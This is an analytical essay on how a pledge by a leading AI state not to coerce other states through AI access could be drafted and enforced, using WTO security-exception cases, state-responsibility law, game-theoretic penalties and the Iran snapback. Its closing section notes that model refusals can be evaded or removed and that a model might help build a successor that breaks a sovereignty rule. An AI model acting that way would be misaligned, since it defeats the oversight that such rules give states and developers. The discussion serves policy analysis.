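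Suppose a country runs its tax office and hospital bookings on an AI model hosted by a company in the leading AI state. The two governments are in a dispute over the country's digital tax. On March 1, the leading state orders the company to suspend the country's access. It says thieves have stolen passwords from the tax office and could use the model for cyberattacks.

The government gave the order, so it is answerable. It may act without notice in an emergency, but it must give its reasons by March 4. It writes that it will restore access once the tax office has replaced its passwords. Whether this is a breach depends on what happens next.

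| What happens | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| The tax office replaces its passwords on March 6, and access returns the next day | No breach |
| The leader had in fact given no reasons by March 4 | Breach of the duty to give reasons, but no proof of coercion |
| On March 8 the leader's trade minister offers to restore access if the country repeals the tax | Breach of the listed ban, even if the theft was real |
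| The tax office replaces its passwords, but access stays off until June and nobody makes a demand | Possible breach of the general test |

The duty to give reasons helps most in the June case. If the leader has written that it shut off access because of the passwords, it will struggle to explain why access stayed off after the tax office replaced them. Without a written reason, it could keep changing its explanation. It might try to avoid committing itself by writing that access will return when its security agencies are satisfied, so the text should require a condition that the other state can meet and observers can check.

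A careful leader would never mention the tax. Suppose the country repeals it on March 20 and access returns on March 21. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, because a security review could have ended that day. The country could ask what had changed, and whether customers elsewhere had also lost access after thieves stole their passwords. If those customers had kept access, the security explanation would look much weaker.

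### Self-defence and countermeasures

A state can also admit that it broke a promise but claim an excuse. A pledge has to specify which excuses are valid, or states will argue about excuses instead of the breach itself.

Self-defence is the least controversial exception. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an act is not wrongful if it is lawful self-defence under the United Nations Charter. The leading AI state could therefore disable an attacker's military computers if it came under armed attack. The definition should specify whether the attack must already have begun, since a state with excellent AI may claim to have predicted one.

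Countermeasures are easier to abuse. In the invented case, the leader could claim that it suspended the model because the digital tax broke a trade agreement. It would have to be right about the agreement. The International Law Commission (2001) warns in its draft commentary that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the original wrong. The leader would normally also have to call on the country to comply, announce its response and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate, as reversible as possible, and meant to secure compliance rather than punish. It may not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights, so a countermeasure that stopped hospitals from treating patients would be hard to defend.

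A state needs to justify an act as a countermeasure only if the act would otherwise breach an obligation to the other state. The commission distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct such as ending voluntary aid. If no treaty entitles a country to the leader's AI, cutting off its access is usually retorsion, and the leader does not have to justify it. A legally binding pledge would turn some of those cut-offs into breaches.

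A treaty can also bar states from suspending particular obligations as a countermeasure. Drafters could protect the listed bans this way, so that no government could lawfully respond to an illegal tariff by hiding malware in a hospital's computers.

### Who judges a security claim

Essential security is the excuse most likely to make the pledge meaningless, because the state claiming it may be the only one that knows the facts. Trade law has the same problem. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a WTO member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

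A WTO panel first interpreted this exception in 2019. Russia had restricted road and rail cargo from Ukraine that was crossing Russia on its way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that it had sole discretion over its security and that the panel could only note its claim. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains how the panel divided the question:

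- *Whether there was an emergency.* The panel decided this for itself, as an objective fact. An emergency had to go beyond political or economic differences and involve armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability.
- *What Russia's security interests were.* Russia could define these, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they were genuine.
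- *Whether the restrictions were necessary.* Russia could decide this too, unless it was implausible that the restrictions protected those interests.

Russia won. The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that the restrictions could plausibly be a response to it.

In the invented case, a dispute over a digital tax would not be an emergency under this test. But stolen passwords might not be one either, so a pledge that copied the trade rule could deny the leader a defence it deserved. A better test would be whether there was credible evidence that someone could misuse the model.

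The plausibility test has the opposite weakness of being very easy to pass. Switching off a model is a plausible response to stolen passwords even if the leader mainly wants a tax repealed. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the Russian case, finds obvious economic motives for the transit restrictions and questions whether Russia applied them in good faith. It also notes that nobody knows whether a panel would demand more proof in a dispute further from armed conflict. Most disputes over access to AI would be of that kind.

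The United States objects even to this much review. As a third party in the Russian case, it argued that a panel could not review such claims, and it called the panel's report "seriously flawed". In March 2026 it proposed that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation of the exception, under which each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether the required circumstances existed. A panel would only record that the member had cited security.

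Under that rule, the leader in the invented case could cite security on March 1 and the panel could go no further, despite the trade minister's offer a week later. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, argues that the American position has no support in the exception's text, purpose or negotiating history. Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, objects that the position would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that most developing countries could not use. A pledge with the same exception would also be unequal, since few countries have any advanced AI to withhold.

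The American government makes a serious argument that lawsuits over security are futile, because no state would withdraw a measure it considered essential. A government that believes a model is helping criminals attack its power stations will not switch the model back on when a three-member panel rules that it should.

An earlier American proposal offers a possible compromise. According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), the Biden administration also proposed, in December 2024, letting states judge their own security. But an affected member could still have brought a "non-violation" claim to make up for lost trade benefits, without a finding that anyone broke the rules. The March 2026 proposal does not mention such claims.

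The law of state responsibility leaves room for something similar, because a valid excuse does not settle whether a state must still pay for the damage. On this approach, the leader could keep the model off but might have to pay for the disruption to the country's hospitals and tax office. A false security claim would then cost money, and no panel would need to examine secret intelligence. The clause could add:

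> 5. A party that has met its duties under paragraph 4 may restrict access to prevent a specific danger from the AI if the restriction could plausibly reduce that danger. It shall compensate the other state for harm the restriction causes to public services after the first 30 days. It may not offer to lift the restriction in return for an unrelated concession.

A leader might object to paying for a danger it did not create. The 30-day free period is meant to address this objection. That is ample time to replace stolen passwords, but not enough to repair a flaw in the model itself.

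### What a finding of breach should trigger

If the pledge is legally binding, the leader in the invented case would have to restore access and compensate the country, and perhaps promise not to repeat the breach. A political pledge has no such consequences unless its text specifies them.

The text must also specify who may respond if the leader refuses. The International Law Commission allows the injured state to take countermeasures, but a small country that has just lost its tax system can do little to hurt an AI-leading state. If the leader owes the promise to a whole group, other members can demand that it stop. The commission left open whether they may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf, and called the practice controversial. A pledge meant to protect weak states should therefore state that each party owes it to all the others, and list what they may do together.

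The response should also depend on the breach. A state that answers late might lose its security defence, while secret access to nuclear forces would justify much heavier penalties and require much stronger proof. Someone must also decide whether a breach has occurred, and the EU's procedure for finding coercion shows that governments outside a dispute may be reluctant to vote that it has. One solution is for a small panel to report on the facts and for its finding to stand unless most of the parties reject it.

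### How large the penalty must be

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show when a promise like this is believable. The leader is either restrained, and gains nothing from dominating others, or aggressive, and gains *V*. Its rival doesn't know which. The game has three steps:

1. The leader decides whether to make a pledge that it would lose *m* by breaking.
2. The rival decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*.
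3. If there is no war, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses more than it would have lost in the war. If it does not, both sides get zero.

Suppose *V* is 40, *m* is 100 and *c* is 20. An aggressive leader that broke the pledge would get 40 − 100 = −60, so it does better by keeping the pledge. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to attack. Either type of leader prefers to make the pledge, because without it the rival would assume the leader was aggressive and attack, and the leader would lose 20. In general, the pledge holds only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

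The pledge therefore reassures the rival by changing what the leader would gain from domination. It does not reveal the leader's character, since an aggressive leader makes the pledge too. A sacrifice that the leader makes whatever it does later, such as an expensive gesture of goodwill, does not change that gain. An aggressive leader would gladly make the sacrifice to avoid a war and then dominate its rivals anyway.

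The result also depends on who governs. If a later government valued domination at 120, a penalty of 100 would not deter it. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival should wait only if the probability of such a change is at most *c* divided by the rival's loss from being dominated. If that loss is 200, the limit is 10 percent.

In Patell and Guest's game, a leader that breaks the pledge always incurs the penalty. This makes sense for destroying a country, which other states would certainly notice, but not for a hidden breach. We can extend their model by adding a probability *d* that other states detect the breach and impose the penalty. The leader then expects to lose *d* × *m*.

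| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a breach | Leader with a gain of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | Keeps the pledge |
| 40% | 40 | Gains nothing by breaking it |
| 30% | 30 | Breaks the pledge |

If the chance of detection were 30 percent, the penalty would have to be at least 133 to deter the leader, and false alarms would raise that figure.

The penalty may also shrink as the lead grows. If the penalty fell to 33, the leader would break the pledge even if everyone saw it do so. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would not depend on whether other states are later willing or able to act.

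### Escrow and automatic penalties

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. If the leader put up assets worth more to it than domination, it would have a reason to keep its pledge even if nobody else dared to punish it.

It is hard to decide when to return the assets, because a leader that recovers them on a fixed date can wait until the day after and then break the pledge. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which the leader could keep in another country indefinitely and still use over the internet. If the leader broke the pledge, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

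The right amount is also hard to set, because AI might make the leader so rich that a sum that is enormous today becomes trivial. Suppose the leader puts up assets worth 50 and would gain 40 by breaking its pledge. If the economy and the gain both grow tenfold, the assets no longer deter a breach unless the leader adds to them. A leader with overwhelming military power could also take the assets back by force. It would have to attack the custodian at the same time as the victim, because the custodian could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the attack, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to do that.

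The custodian would gain power of its own. A small country that held a large share of the leader's chips could try to win a trade dispute by threatening to declare a breach. The custodian should therefore act only when someone else has found a breach.

Automatic degradation would replace the custodian with a machine. If sensors found credible evidence that the leader had launched a first strike, the mechanism would lock or destroy some of the leader's key assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. The leader could not stop the mechanism by persuasion, but a rival might trigger it with forged evidence. The larger the penalty, the more assurance the leader would want against such forgery. The leader might also evade the mechanism by building new systems outside it.

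Such a mechanism is conceivable for a missile attack, which sensors can detect. It would be reckless for most of the conduct in the illustrative clause, because sensors can't detect whether a government switched off a model for security reasons or to pressure another state into changing a tax.

### The Iran snapback

The closest precedent for an automatic penalty is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but allowed any party to the deal to report that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto. Any permanent member could block the vote and so bring the sanctions back, and none could protect Iran by vetoing their return.

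France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure on August 28, 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the sanctions relief. The three governments said the sanctions had returned at the end of September, but Iran, Russia and China disputed this.

Much of the dispute was about the trigger. The Council's resolution required only a notification and a 30-day wait. But the deal, annexed to the resolution, described earlier steps: a joint commission, then foreign ministers, then an optional advisory board. Iran, Russia and China said the Europeans had not completed these steps, so their notification was invalid. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had used the same argument against Iran when it reduced its commitments after the United States left the deal.

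The penalty formally took effect but was hard to enforce. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia or China can block its decisions. In September 2026 it still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Council never approved members for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. On September 17 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

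A snapback for AI would therefore need a single text setting out exactly which steps had to come first. It would also need a monitoring body that the accused state and its allies could not disable, with members appointed before any dispute began. The Council could restore old sanctions on Iran, but the AI-leading state has none to restore, so the parties would have to agree on penalties in advance and suspend them. These might include limits on selling it critical minerals, though it could ignore those limits if it no longer needed the minerals.

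### Sovereignty in AI specifications

Another approach is to train the leading state's AI to refuse to help with a breach. Developers already train models to follow model specifications, documents that describe how they want a model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding to these a rule to respect other states' sovereignty. If every American model reliably followed it, the United States could not use them to violate that sovereignty. The rule would work even after the American lead became decisive, because it would not depend on anyone's ability to punish a breach.

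Developers cannot yet make models that reliable. Training sometimes fails, and users find ways around refusals. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply, so other states would need proof that the government was using the version it had shown them. A model that obeyed the rule might still help build a successor that broke it, or invent a weapon that worked without any AI. If developers found a way to make the rule permanent, they could use the same method to make a bad rule permanent.

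The model would also have to recognise a breach. It could refuse a request to pose as thousands of foreign voters, because the request itself shows what the user wants. An order to close a foreign ministry's account would be harder to judge, because the reason might be stolen passwords or a dispute over a tax. The bans listed in the illustrative clause would therefore be easier to train into a model than the general test.

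Even an imperfect specification could be useful if it were public. Patell and Guest propose a public process for changing specifications, with audits whenever someone removes a guarantee. A duty of procedure would require the leader to announce that it was deleting the rule on sovereignty, and other states could ask why. The leader could avoid the question by deleting the rule only from a secret copy.
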